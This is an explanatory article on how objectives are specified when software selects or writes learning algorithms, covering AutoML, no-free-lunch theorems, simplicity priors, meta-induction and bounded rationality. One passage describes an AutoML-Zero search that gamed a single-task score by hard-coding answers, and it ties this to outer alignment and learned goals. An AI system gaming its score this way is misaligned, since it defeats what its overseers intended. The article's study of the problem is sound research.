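# Specifying objectives for automated selection among learning algorithms

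## What automated selection among learning algorithms is

Automated selection among learning algorithms is the use of software to choose a learning algorithm and its settings for building a predictive model from a given dataset. Data scientists have long made this choice by hand, based on experience, an algorithm's reputation, or trial and error. Programs developed in the field of automated machine learning, or AutoML, make the choice for them, and some newer programs also write learning algorithms. Every such program needs a measure for comparing candidates. It is an open question whether people must supply that measure or whether a search could find it.

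### Learners, models and data

A *learner* is a learning algorithm together with its settings. To build a spam filter, for example, a learner takes in *training data*, which consists of emails paired with their correct labels, and returns a *model*, a function that assigns a label to any email, including new ones. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard setup. A *loss function* measures how far each prediction is from the truth, and the learner's task is to find a model with low *risk*, which is the expected loss over all possible cases. Nobody can compute the risk directly because the probabilities of these cases are unknown, so people estimate it from a sample.

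The sample must contain only emails the learner was not trained on, because a learner that memorised its training emails would label every one of them correctly and might be useless on new ones. Practitioners therefore hold back two sets of data from training. They use *validation data* to choose among learners, and *test data*, which play no part in that choice, for one final estimate of how well the chosen model does.

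### Rice's formulation

The general problem of choosing among algorithms is older than AutoML and not limited to machine learning. John Rice, a computer scientist at Purdue University, first formalised it in *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975), a technical report that appeared in print the following year. The report starts from the fact that different algorithms do best on different problems. *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (Kotthoff, 2012) restates Rice's model as a space of problems, a space of algorithms, and a measure of how each algorithm performs on each problem. The aim is to find a selector, which is a mapping from problems to algorithms, that yields high performance. In practice the selector uses *features* of a problem, such as its size, because it has to choose before anyone has run all the candidates.

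*ASlib* (2015), a benchmark library for this kind of selection, has the modern definition. The task is to find the selector $s$ that optimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\; m(i, s(i)).$$

Here $i$ is a problem drawn from a distribution $P$, $s(i)$ is the algorithm the selector picks for it, $m(i, s(i))$ is that algorithm's performance on the problem, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems. When the algorithms are learners, each problem is a whole dataset. The algorithms, the problems and the measure $m$ are given, and $s$ is to be found.

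Rice also asked what "best" should mean for the selector. Ideally, it would choose the best algorithm for every problem. Three weaker versions require only one algorithm per class of problems, the best selector within a restricted family, or both, with as little loss of performance as possible. Kotthoff notes that the weaker versions are the common ones because there is rarely enough data for the ideal. Kotthoff also describes researchers who judged selectors by criteria that their performance measure left out. Some passed over the best-performing selector for one that was easier to understand, and others chose one that needed less computation. Some of these criteria can be included in $m$ (*ASlib* requires it to cover the computation needed for features), but someone has to decide to include them.

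### The combined selection problem

Most learning algorithms have *hyperparameters*, settings that someone must fix before training starts: the number of layers in a neural network, say, or the number of examples that a branch of a decision tree must hold. A good algorithm with bad settings can lose to a mediocre one with good settings, so it makes little sense to choose the algorithm first and tune it afterwards. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2013), in *Auto-WEKA*, treated the two choices as one, which they named combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation:

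$$A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}} \in \underset{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \;\; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of algorithms, and $A^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th of them. $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of all settings that this algorithm allows, and $\lambda$ is one of them, so $A^{(j)}_{\lambda}$ is a learner in the sense above. The data are split in $k$ different ways. In split $i$, the learner trains on $D^{(i)}_{\text{train}}$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the resulting model's loss on $D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}$. The sum divided by $k$ is the average loss over the splits. "Argmin" means the candidate or candidates with the smallest average, and the stars mark one such candidate. For $\mathcal{L}$, Thornton and colleagues used the misclassification rate,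 the share of cases that the model labels wrongly.

The splits come from *$k$-fold cross-validation*, which divides the data into $k$ equal parts, or folds. Each fold is used once as validation data while the learner trains on the rest.

Suppose a user has 1,200 emails labelled as spam or not spam. The user sets aside 200 as test data and splits the other 1,000 into five folds of 200. The selector compares three learners: a decision tree, which classifies an email through a short series of yes-or-no questions; a nearest-neighbour learner, which gives an email the majority label of the five most similar training emails; and logistic regression, which weights the words in an email to estimate the probability that it is spam. Each learner trains five times on 800 emails, with a different fold left out each time, and the selector counts its mistakes on the fold left out.

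| Learner | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 22 | 26 | 24 | 20 | 28 | 12.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 18 | 32 | 17 | 18 | 20 | 10.5% |
| Logistic regression | 19 | 20 | 18 | 21 | 17 | 9.5% |

Logistic regression wins, so the user trains it once more on all 1,000 emails and runs the result on the 200 test emails. If it gets 21 of them wrong, the error estimate to report is 10.5%, not the 9.5% used to select it. Nearest neighbour lost because of one bad fold, though it made fewer mistakes than logistic regression on three of the five folds.

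Auto-WEKA searched over 39 classification algorithms from WEKA, a free machine learning package, along with methods for choosing which features of the data to use. Even if each hyperparameter could take at most ten values, there would be more than $10^{47}$ combinations. That is too many to try, so Auto-WEKA used Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model of how loss depends on settings, uses the model to pick a promising candidate, runs the candidate, and updates the model with the result, repeating until time runs out. On the 21 datasets that Thornton and colleagues tried, Auto-WEKA often gave much better classification than the standard methods of selection and tuning.

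### Three levels of objective

The email run had different objectives at two levels. Logistic regression adjusts its weights to reduce a *training loss*, usually one that penalises the model for giving the true label a low probability. The selector counted only wrong labels. Nearest neighbour has no training loss, since it trains by storing the examples, but the selector could still rank it against the other two algorithms. The inventors of each algorithm chose any training loss it uses, and whoever set up the selection chose the *validation score*, the number of folds and the rule that the lowest average wins.

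A third level appears once somebody asks whether the selector is any good. Auto-sklearn is an AutoML system, and Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2020), in *Auto-Sklearn 2.0*, judge such a system $S$ by its error over a whole distribution of datasets:

$$GE(S) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim P(\mathcal{D})}\left[\,\widehat{GE}\left(S(D),\, D\right)\right]$$

$GE$ stands for generalisation error, the expected loss on new cases. $S(D)$ is the model the system delivers given dataset $D$, the hat marks an estimate from a finite sample, and $P(\mathcal{D})$ is the distribution that datasets come from. Since this distribution is unknown, like the one behind the emails, the researchers take a plain average over the datasets they have instead.

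This average raises a difficulty that the email run did not have, because an error of 2% may be poor on an easy dataset and 20% may be excellent on a hard one. Feurer and colleagues therefore rescaled the errors when they built a portfolio of configurations for the system to try first. On each dataset, the best result observed counts as 0 and the worst as 1. A system that goes from worst to best then gains the same credit whether the error fell from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%. This convention is sensible, but a hospital with one dataset that matters more than all the others would want a different one. At this level people fixed the collection of datasets, the equal weight of each, the rescaling and the time limit. AutoML, in the paper's words, "opens a myriad of high-level design decisions", and Auto-sklearn 2.0 automates some of them by choosing its own search policy for each new dataset.

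### From menus to whole algorithms

Auto-WEKA could only choose from algorithms that people had already written. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed this restriction. It represents a learning algorithm as a program with three parts: one sets up the memory, one makes a prediction and one learns from the correct label. All three start out empty, and the search can fill them with any of 65 basic operations, such as multiplying a number by a vector. The researchers purposely left out derivatives and every concept specific to machine learning.

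The evolutionary search keeps a population of programs. At each step it draws a few at random, copies the best of them with a random change, adds the copy and discards the oldest program. The best program is the one with the highest median accuracy over a set of small image-classification tasks. (By the median, nearest neighbour would have been selected in the email run, with 18 mistakes to 19.) Each task is to tell apart two classes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, which gives 45 possible pairs. The researchers used 36 pairs to guide the search and the other nine to choose among the programs it found, and kept the CIFAR-10 test set for a final check. On that test set, the best evolved algorithm reached 84.06% accuracy, against 82.22% for a simple neural network and 77.65% for logistic regression. Both of these were designed by hand and tuned with as much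 computing time as it took to find and tune the evolved algorithm.

People specified less than in Auto-WEKA, but they still specified everything that determined what counted as success. In one experiment in the paper, the number of tasks they included in the score determined whether the same search method found a learning algorithm. The researchers generated artificial tasks from small "teacher" neural networks and tested whether evolution could recover the teacher's code. When they scored programs on a single task, the search produced a program with the right answers written into it as constants, so it could answer without learning. When they scored programs on as many as a hundred tasks, each needing different constants, the search produced backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks.

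Language models have since widened the space again. *stratum* (Phani, Strauss and Schelter, 2026) describes agents that write and run thousands of complete machine learning programs, guided by performance on held-out data. A small, much-copied example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released as open code. A language-model agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes, checks the score and tries again. The agent may change anything in the file, including the architecture and the optimiser. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text held out from training; lower is better.

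Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, used autoresearch to compare such agents with older search methods, giving each method 24 hours of training time on one processor and three separate runs. The starting code scored about 0.991. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, lowered this to an average of 0.9770 by rewriting the code. A classical method from the same family as Auto-WEKA's, which could only adjust 14 fixed hyperparameters, reached 0.9768. The difference is far smaller than the variation between runs, so the two are best treated as tied. A hybrid, in which the same language model saw the internal state of a classical optimiser and could override some of its proposals, did best at 0.9739. All the methods were optimising the same score. The experimenters also had to choose a score for crashes,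 and assigned 100 to any run that ran out of memory so that the optimisers would learn to avoid such settings.

Karpathy expects the approach to spread to "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Inventing methods has proved harder than improving a score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) report that AI can already optimise defined metrics. They also asked agents to find a training technique as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. On the measure chosen by the test's designers, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

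### Two regresses

Software has thus moved from choosing learners from a list to writing them, while people still supply the measure of success. It is an open question whether a search among learners always needs a standard from outside itself, or could produce its own or do without one. Arguments about this involve two regresses. The *regress of methods* concerns how to choose. Choosing well among learners takes a method, that method has rivals, and choosing among the rivals takes a further method. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe the search for a good learner as a decision problem in itself, one that uses resources and has limited time. Moving up a level does not produce a universal winner either. The "no free lunch" theorems state that all algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, and Kotthoff points out that they would apply to selectors as well, though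 their practical relevance is in dispute. The *regress of standards* concerns what to choose for. Anyone who judges the misclassification rate as a criterion for a spam filter relies on some further criterion, perhaps the harm a lost email does to the person waiting for it, and that criterion can be challenged in the same way. An answer to one regress need not answer the other. A selector that could instantly find the exact minimum of the combined formula would end the regress of methods for that formula, but it would not settle whether $\mathcal{L}$ was the right thing to minimise. Even if everyone agreed on $\mathcal{L}$, they would still have $10^{47}$ combinations and no settled way to search them.

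## The view that people must supply the criterion

On this view, the criterion for selecting a learner must come from outside the search. One argument for this is that "best" means nothing until somebody ranks the possible outcomes. A separate argument is that data alone cannot show which learner will do best on unseen cases, so any choice among learners also relies on expectations about those cases.

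### Ranking the outcomes

In the email run, logistic regression won by average error and nearest neighbour would have won by median error. Nothing in the 1,000 emails favours the average over the median, or even low error over high error. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares a search that moves towards low values of a function with one that moves towards high values. The two work in the same way, and only somebody who wants low values has a reason to prefer the first. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) makes a similar observation about agents that collect rewards between 0 and 1. Replacing every reward $r$ with $1 - r$ turns an agent that earns as much as possible into one that earns as little as possible.

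A search could try different criteria as well as different learners. It would then need a way to rank the criteria, which leads back to the regress of standards.

### Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose everyone agrees to rank spam filters by their error rate on new emails. It is still unclear which learner to choose. David Wolpert, now at the Santa Fe Institute, published the best-known result on this in 1996, and Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, restates it. There is a finite set of inputs and a finite set of labels, and a target function $f$ gives each input its true label. A learner sees $m$ inputs with their labels and returns a model. Let $C$ be the share of the remaining inputs that the model labels wrongly. Then for any two learners $A$ and $B$,

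$$\sum_{f} \mathbb{E}\left[C \mid f, m, A\right] = \sum_{f} \mathbb{E}\left[C \mid f, m, B\right],$$

where the sum runs over every possible target function.

The theorem has several assumptions. $C$ leaves out the training inputs, whose labels a learner could memorise. The training labels depend only on the target's values at those inputs, so its values elsewhere cannot affect them. The loss must be "homogeneous", as it is when every wrong label counts as one mistake and every right label as none. The sum gives every target function the same weight, however strange.

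A small case shows why the theorem holds. In it, each email is described by whether it contains a link and whether its sender is unknown. This gives four kinds of email, each either always spam or never spam. The training data cover the two kinds with links, and both are spam. The two kinds without links can be labeled in four ways, which the theorem treats as equally likely.

The table shows how many of the two unseen kinds of email each of three learners labels correctly. The majority learner predicts whichever label was more common in training, so it labels both kinds as spam. The anti-majority learner predicts the less common label, so it labels neither as spam. The third learner uses the rule that an email is spam if it has a link or an unknown sender, which fits the training data perfectly.

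| True labels (unknown sender, known sender) | Majority | Anti-majority | Link or unknown sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, spam | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Spam, not spam | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Not spam, spam | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Not spam, not spam | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every other learner has the same average. Whatever it predicts for emails from unknown senders is right under two of the four labellings, and the same is true for known senders, so on average it gets one of the two right. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the general count. With $n$ inputs, $k$ labels and $m$ inputs seen, exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data (four here), and at any unseen input each label occurs in $k^{n-m-1}$ of them (two here).

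Most people would guess the second row, because spam tends to come from strangers. But they know this from experience with email, and the two training examples don't show it.

### Choosing the worst learner on purpose

Wolpert argues that cross-validation does not avoid the problem, even though it tests learners on data they were not trained on. He compares it with *anti-cross-validation*, which runs the same tests but picks the learner that did worst.

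Cross-validation and anti-cross-validation can each choose between the majority and anti-majority learners. Both train each learner on one of the two kinds of email with links, test it on the other, and then swap the two kinds. The majority learner is right both times and the anti-majority learner is wrong both times, so cross-validation chooses the first and anti-cross-validation chooses the second. As the table shows, both choices average one right out of two. In general, a selector with a fixed list of candidates takes in data and returns a model, so it is itself a learner and the theorem applies to it too.

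If the last row of the table were true, cross-validation would get both unseen kinds wrong and anti-cross-validation would get both right. Wolpert still does not recommend anti-cross-validation, and finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. He concludes that scientists who trust cross-validation implicitly assume something about which problems occur, and that this assumption is very hard to express mathematically.

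### Learning from past problems

An obvious response is to check which learners have done well before, and selectors often work this way. Zhu and Ler (2026), in *LLM-Driven Performance-Space Augmentation for Meta-learning-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained a selector to recommend algorithms for predicting numerical quantities. They had only 42 real datasets, so they used a language model to generate 730 artificial ones, and the recommendations improved.

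Choosing an algorithm by its record on past problems works only if future problems resemble past ones. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the counting argument still applies when each whole problem is treated as a single input and the function that solves it as its label. However many problems the selector has seen, every possible next function occurs in equally many of the remaining continuations. Wolpert gives the example of two professors who design search algorithms. Even if Professor Smith's algorithms have usually beaten Professor Jones's, there are as many possible worlds in which that pattern reverses as in which it continues. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes the same point about methods in general, arguing that any procedure for deciding whether a way of framing a problem is adequate is itself a frame and faces the same difficulty.

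Ebtekar and colleagues also apply the argument to evolution. They imagine a huge population of creatures, each hard-wired to compute some function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day the creatures are tested on one number, and only those that give the right answer survive. If all functions are equally common in the first generation, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. If simple functions are more common at the start, and the right answers follow a simple function, the survivors do better. They suggest that in nature, molecules form simple computing devices more readily than complicated ones. No person supplied that bias, so the theorem supports the claim that expectations must come from outside the data, but not the stronger claim that they must come from people.

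### What the theorem leaves out

Wolpert describes the designer of a search algorithm as specifying two things: a distribution $P(f)$ over the problems that might come up, usually left implicit, and a performance measure $\Phi$. The probability that algorithm $A$ reaches performance $\varphi$ after $m$ evaluations is then

$$P(\varphi \mid A, m) = \sum_f P(f)\, D_A(f),$$

where $D_A(f)$ is the probability that $A$ reaches $\varphi$ on problem $f$, as measured by $\Phi$. An algorithm does well if it scores highly on the problems that are likely to occur.

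The no-free-lunch theorem is about $P(f)$ and takes the performance measure as given. Even perfect knowledge of $P(f)$ would not settle what to do. Suppose a filter knows that an email has an 80% chance of being spam. If both mistakes are equally bad, the filter should bin it. If losing a real email is ten times as bad as letting spam through, binning has an expected loss of $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ and delivering has an expected loss of 0.8, so the filter should deliver it. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how somebody weighs the two mistakes.

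The measure can even determine whether the theorem holds. Suppose learners forecast the probability that a label is 1 rather than 0, and the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the label. When both labels are equally likely, a forecast of 0.5 always has a loss of 0.25, while a confident forecast of 0 or 1 has a loss of either 0 or 1, averaging 0.5. Cautious learners therefore have a lower average loss than confident ones, even when all labellings are weighted equally.

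### Is equal weighting fair?

The most common criticism of the theorem is that it weights all target functions equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely whatever the data, no amount of data can help, so all learners do equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to think our world is like this.

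Wolpert replies that the theorem does not depend on believing in equal weights. A second version averages over all possible distributions $P(f)$ instead of over all functions. If one learner beats another under some distributions, it must lose correspondingly under the others. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers that this brings the equal weighting back at a higher level. Schurz seems to be right, because Wolpert's own proof for search algorithms relies on the fact that, by symmetry, averaging over all distributions gives every function the same probability.

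Sterkenburg and Grünwald state a weaker result that does not need equal weighting. For any learner that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well, so no such learner is best everywhere. They also cite results by Gordon Belot on predicting sequences. Some of these show that every method has a rival that succeeds in every case where it does and in others too, so some methods in that setting are better than others but none is best.

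Other critics say that real problems are far from random. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* argues that the world is full of structure that learners can exploit. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* adds that neural networks are biased towards the kind of structure that real problems share. Wolpert agrees that real problems are not uniformly distributed, and thinks this is why some learners do better in practice. But this fact alone is not enough to determine which learner to use. The critics are supplying an expectation about which problems occur, and the theorem shows only that a learner needs such an expectation.

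### Simplicity priors

The best-developed proposal is to expect simple answers. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the numbers 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps around at 19. A function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the task is to predict its value at 0. The obvious guess is $f(x) = x$, which gives 0, but $f(x) = x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$ fits all three points just as well and gives 9. A preference for simplicity favours $f(x) = x$.

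In 1964 Ray Solomonoff made this preference precise. *Solomonoff induction* considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs count more. No computer can carry this out in full, but it serves as an ideal for prediction.

However, a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more formally on the *reference machine*, an idealised computer that runs the programs. A language could have a one-letter command for the cubic above and need a long program for $f(x) = x$. Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can present any set of expectations as a preference for simplicity by choosing a language with short codes for whatever one expects.

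In prediction, a poor choice of reference machine does limited harm. Any reference machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so Leike and Hutter explain that changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. That constant can be too large for the guarantee to be useful, as when someone with 1,000 emails to classify is guaranteed at most 5,000 mistakes. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* notes that the error bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large on a particular sequence.

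For agents that act, Leike and Hutter show that the choice of machine can be disastrous. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that weights every computable environment by its simplicity and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Let $\xi$ be the usual weighted mixture of environments, and pick any computable policy, such as doing nothing. Now imagine an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Form the new mixture

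$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. This is still a legitimate universal mixture, because every computable environment keeps some weight. While the agent follows the policy, $\nu$ and $\xi$ look identical, so nothing it observes can change their relative weights. If it departs from the policy, it can expect a reward of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, since $\nu$ pays nothing. AIXI will therefore do nothing for as long as it expects doing nothing to earn more than $\varepsilon$.

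The Legg-Hutter measure, which has been offered as a universal criterion, defines an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. Simplicity is measured relative to a reference machine, so whoever chooses the machine strongly influences how the agents rank. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI built on one reference machine can score close to the minimum when measured on another, and that for some machines doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

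There is no agreed way to pick the reference machine. One attempt weighted each machine by how easily other machines could simulate it, but the weights do not converge. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine. A short translator would not always help either, because with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, Leike and Hutter's troublesome machine needs only ten extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one.

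Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing absolute simplicity with *accessibility*, which depends on what the predictor already has. The words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to identify the play for someone who has a copy, but anyone else needs the full text. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that if Solomonoff induction starts from everything the predictor can access, a rival can predict better only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data. What an AI program can access includes its own code, its storage and any networks it can reach. This is a good answer to the problem of expectations, because nobody has to write down a prior. But the result is about prediction and provides no way to rank outcomes that matter for other reasons.

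### Learners that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the theorem relies on a misleading picture of a learner as a function of data alone. Many standard methods also need the user to supply a *model*, which here means a set of candidate answers or a prior over them. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "model" means a single answer.) Such a method can be judged by how well it does relative to that model.

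Cross-validation is their clearest case. In a simplified version, a selector trains $m$ candidate learners on half of the data and picks the one with the lowest error on the other half. If there are $n$ examples in total, all drawn independently from the same source, the expected error of the chosen learner is at most

$$\min_{k} \mathcal{E}_k + \sqrt{\frac{\log m}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the expected error of candidate $k$ after training on half the data. With three candidates and 1,000 emails, the extra term is about 3.3 percentage points. For the $10^{47}$ combinations that Auto-WEKA faced, it would be 33 points with 1,000 examples but only 3.3 points with 100,000. With enough data, cross-validation finds something close to the best candidate and anti-cross-validation finds something close to the worst.

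This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. In the small case, with two candidates and two training examples, the extra term is 0.59, which guarantees almost nothing. If labels are random over a large set of inputs, the best and worst candidates will both be wrong about half the time, so it hardly matters which one the selector picks.

Wolpert also objects that guarantees of this kind fix the true target and average over the samples that might have come up, whereas a real user knows the sample and needs a prior to infer the target from it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, grants that drawing conclusions from one particular sample requires an extra step of reasoning, but still accepts such guarantees as a justification. Sterkenburg uses them to defend a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. Limited sets of candidates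 come with a guarantee that error on the training data is close to error on new data, and very flexible sets do not, so someone who wants the guarantee has a reason to accept a somewhat worse fit to the training data in exchange for simplicity.

The user still has to choose the candidates. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that defending this choice leads to a regress, since each assumption rests on earlier conclusions that also depended on assumptions. They add that the regress soon becomes the old philosophical problem of induction, which asks why we should expect the future to resemble the past. Their account makes cross-validation a reasonable method, but people, or something else outside the method, must still supply the candidates.

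### Meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has tried to do without any assumptions about the world. He uses *meta-induction*, which makes a series of predictions by combining those of other methods. In each round it takes the predictions of every method in a pool and gives more weight to the methods that have done better so far. Copying the current leader can fail, because the lead may change at the wrong moments. With suitable weights, though, meta-induction does as well in the long run as the best method in the pool, whatever the sequence of events.

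Wolpert explains that although all methods are equally good on average, one method might be slightly worse than another on many sequences and far better on a few. Meta-induction has this kind of advantage because it never falls far behind the best method in its pool, while a method in the pool can fall far behind it. Wolpert accepts the mathematics but denies that it solves the problem of induction. Under standard Bayesian decision theory, an advantage in such head-to-head comparisons is no reason to choose a method. Wolpert also argues that the guarantees are weak for real science, where researchers consider only a few theories at a time and rarely switch between them.

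Schurz replies that equal weighting gives a probability of zero to every infinite sequence on which meta-induction beats inferior methods, although there are uncountably many such sequences. These are the only sequences on which intelligent prediction could work, so it makes little sense to rule them out in advance. Schurz says that a rival that does the opposite of meta-induction should be added to the pool. If it does well, meta-induction will learn to follow it.

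The argument depends on what is in the pool. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, objects that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that can handle a growing pool. This objection is especially relevant to programs such as AutoML-Zero, which keep adding new learners. A guarantee of keeping up with the best method found so far does not cover better methods that the search has yet to find. Meta-induction does show that a selector can do without a prior over problems, but the selector still needs a pool of methods and a score for each round, and the weighting rule supplies neither.

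### Outer alignment

These arguments show that a search needs a ranking of outcomes, but any ranking would meet that need. Evolution has selected organisms for reproductive success for billions of years without anyone choosing that criterion. The conclusion that people should supply the criterion requires a further premise, that the search is supposed to serve people.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, start from that premise. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *base objective* for the criterion by which a training process selects among possible systems. *Outer alignment* is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers want. The paper treats separately the possibility that a trained model ends up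 with goals of its own. It is mainly about training a single model, but the same gap can appear when a selector chooses among learners.

The AutoML-Zero program that had the answers written into it is a simple example. It was a success by the single-task score, and a failure only because the researchers wanted a program that could learn, which the score did not measure.

This is the most persuasive reason for a human role. Designers may not have to write the criterion themselves, since software might infer it from how people behave, but it would still have to match what people want. But people can be vague or mistaken about what they want. The AutoML-Zero researchers could recognise the failure at once because they had a clear idea of what learning looks like. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system may not know how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed illness, and it would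 then need to examine its intentions as much as the score.

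## The view that the regress stops at a good-enough judgement

On this view, nobody needs to justify every method of choosing with a higher-level method. At some point a person or a program judges that more thought about how to choose would not be worth the effort, and then chooses. Economists and philosophers developed most of the theory for people with limited time and ability, and computer scientists have since applied it to software. The view mainly answers the regress of methods. Whether it also answers the regress of standards depends on where the standard for "good enough" comes from.

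### How decision theorists state the regress

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, requires people to act on everything that follows logically from what they know, and the digit follows from the definition of π. But computing it could cost more than the prize. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, considers the obvious fix of assuming that people choose the best way to decide, given the effort thinking takes. But if finding the best action is too hard for someone, finding the best way to decide may be too hard as well.

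*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the levels with the choice of how much to save for retirement. At the lowest level, the options are sums of money. The next level adds ways of working out how much to save, the one after that adds ways of choosing among those ways, and so on. In daily life, people do stop somewhere. According to *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (Lin, 2014), the problem is to explain what would make stopping rational.

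The philosopher Holly Smith asked in 1991 whether there is a regress problem here at all. An endless series is not always a fault. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, gives the example of game theorists, who often assume that all the players know the rules, that they all know that they all know them, and so on without end. This assumption is harmless, and it has an equivalent definition that does not mention infinity. For decisions, Mongin considers a regress harmless if, from some level on, going higher no longer changes what the method recommends.

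Mongin then describes a firm for which the answer does not settle, simplifying a model from a 1988 paper with Bernard Walliser. The firm's best output is 100 units when wages are low and 60 when they are high. The firm pays programmers to work this out, and a rule with more distinct outputs costs more to implement. Once the firm counts this cost, it does better to adopt the simpler rule "always produce 100" when wages are low and "always produce 60" when they are high. But this plan is also a rule with two different results, and the firm has not yet counted what the plan costs. Counting that leads to a further plan with the same defect, and so on forever. Mongin concludes that optimising can be irrational, because the principle of optimising does not support its own use.

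The example is less damaging than it looks, because at the low wage the firm produces 100 units whichever level it reasons at. Only the rule behind that decision fails to settle. Mongin also grants that the result depends on the wage affecting costs at every level.

### Satisficing

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, proposed in the 1950s that people often *satisfice* instead of looking for the best option. They decide what would be satisfactory, look at options one at a time, and take the first that qualifies. Thorstad's example is someone booking a hotel room for a conference who wants to pay less than $150, stay within five miles, and have at least three stars and breakfast. This person may pass up an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then book a barely adequate one at the top of the price range. Thorstad still thinks satisficing is often rational, because it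 tends to produce good decisions with a reasonable amount of effort.

In the email run, a satisficer might aim for an error of 11% and try the learners in the order of the table. The decision tree misses the target, with an error of 12%. Nearest neighbour meets it, with 10.5%, so the satisficer never runs logistic regression, which would have reached 9.5%. This saves five training runs but leaves the error one percentage point higher.

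Somebody still has to decide to satisfice, and Mongin notes that Simon never discussed the regress this creates. Mongin argues that simple routines can escape it. For example, a firm could optimise up to some level and then, at every higher level, keep the choice made at the level below. This settles by construction, though Mongin admits that such a routine may be grossly inefficient. A selector that always picks a decision tree settles even faster, so the fact that a method settles is no reason to think that it chooses well.

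### Counting the cost of thinking

The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes more time and effort than it is worth. The statistician Irving Good resolved the apparent paradox by treating the time and effort of thinking as part of the decision. He used the term *Type II rationality* for getting the best expected result after accounting for the time and effort spent deciding. Hüllermeier and colleagues explain that the agent then faces a larger problem, in which it chooses a series of computations followed by an action. The value of each computation is how much it can be expected to improve the action.

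Suppose each level of deliberation takes the spam filter's owner 1.5 hours, and its benefit is the number of hours of spam sorting it saves over the next year.

| Level | What the owner does | Gain | Total gain | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares learners | 8 | 8 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | Chooses a method of comparison | 4 | 12 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | Checks which methods worked on past datasets | 2 | 14 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
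| 4 | Decides which past datasets are a fair guide | 1 | 15 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

The owner should stop after the third level, because the fourth takes 1.5 hours and saves only one. The owner doesn't need a further level to justify this, as long as the numbers in the table are right.

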